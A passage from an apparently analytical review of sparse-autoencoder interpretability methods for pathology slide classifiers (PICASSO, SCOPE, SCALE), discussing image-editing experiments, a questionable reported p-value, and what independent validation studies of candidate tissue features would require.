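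A large remainder doesn't prove that a pattern is new, either. In SCOPE, the remainder also contains the shift used to bring image and text embeddings closer together and the error from keeping only about 25 phrases. The phrase bank may also lack an ordinary term, as it did for liver cancer.

A more useful signal is the accuracy a classifier loses when it uses only the phrases. Researchers could measure this loss for each of the 26 molecular tasks. Where the loss is large, they could train an SAE on the remainders of individual tiles and show pathologists the tiles for the features that best predict the class. A pattern the pathologists recognise would be a term missing from the bank, and a coherent pattern with no name would be a candidate for a new finding.

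### Experiments on images

Editing an image is much easier than running an experiment on tissue. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE and a diffusion model to redraw parts of a slide so that the tissue looks more like another class, then passes the edited slide back to the classifier. The paper tests nine such changes, including normal tissue to tumour and HPV-negative to HPV-positive, on 134 TCGA slides. Six pathologists, who didn't know which method had made each image, preferred SCALE's images to those of other methods in 91.7% of comparisons and found 96.7% of them consistent with the intended class.

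These tests use known classes, and none of them targets a hypothesis from PICASSO or SCOPE. The HPV edits come closest. The SAE in SCALE also associated basaloid cells with HPV-positive tumours and keratin with HPV-negative ones. Editing half of the tissue in HPV-positive slides reduced the predicted probability of HPV to almost zero, but editing all of the tissue in HPV-negative slides raised it to only about 0.7. The classifier may therefore rely on something in HPV-positive tumours that the edited tissue lacked, perhaps the lymphocytes in SCOPE's description.

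SCALE is less suited to testing a single feature. Qin and colleagues found that raising one feature often produced artefacts or unintended changes, so they move all of a tile's activations towards those of an example tile. This makes better pictures, but several features change at once, so the shift in the prediction can't be attributed to any one of them. The pathologists would also find an undescribed pattern harder to review, because they would have no established appearance to compare it with.

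An edited image can show only how a model responds. Kim and colleagues raised lymphocyte features in breast cancer slides to simulate a treatment that gives patients more tumour-fighting lymphocytes. A survival model then predicted lower risk. A model that had learned that patients with more lymphocytes tend to live longer would be expected to predict this whether or not adding lymphocytes would help them. The reported p-value of 4 × 10⁻³¹ also looks wrong. For 76 original and 76 edited cases, the reported test statistic (U = 3,827) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005.

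### Which findings have independent confirmation?

The association between hobnail cells and EGFR mutations has the best independent support of those reported for PICASSO and SCOPE, because pathologists found it in other patients. The HPV hypothesis has partial support from other models. The butterfly test was designed to use traits that were already known. Lazard and colleagues report no outside check for the other 33 hypotheses. The gene links for the two hobnail features are based on the same two patients.

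Nobody has yet confirmed that the two PICASSO features themselves predict the mutation in new patients. If the true correlations are as large as those in TCGA, a study would need about 90 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting the gland-lining feature's correlation, and about 290 for the whole-gland feature's. The true correlations are probably smaller, so a careful study would include more patients.

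Such a study could also show whether PICASSO found anything beyond the known sign. Pathologists would score hobnail cells on each slide without knowing the mutation status or the feature's activation. The gland-lining feature would contain information that the existing term doesn't capture if it still predicted the mutation among patients of the same sex and smoking history whose tumours had the same hobnail score and growth pattern. The first thing to examine would then be the long, tapered shape of the cells' protrusions.
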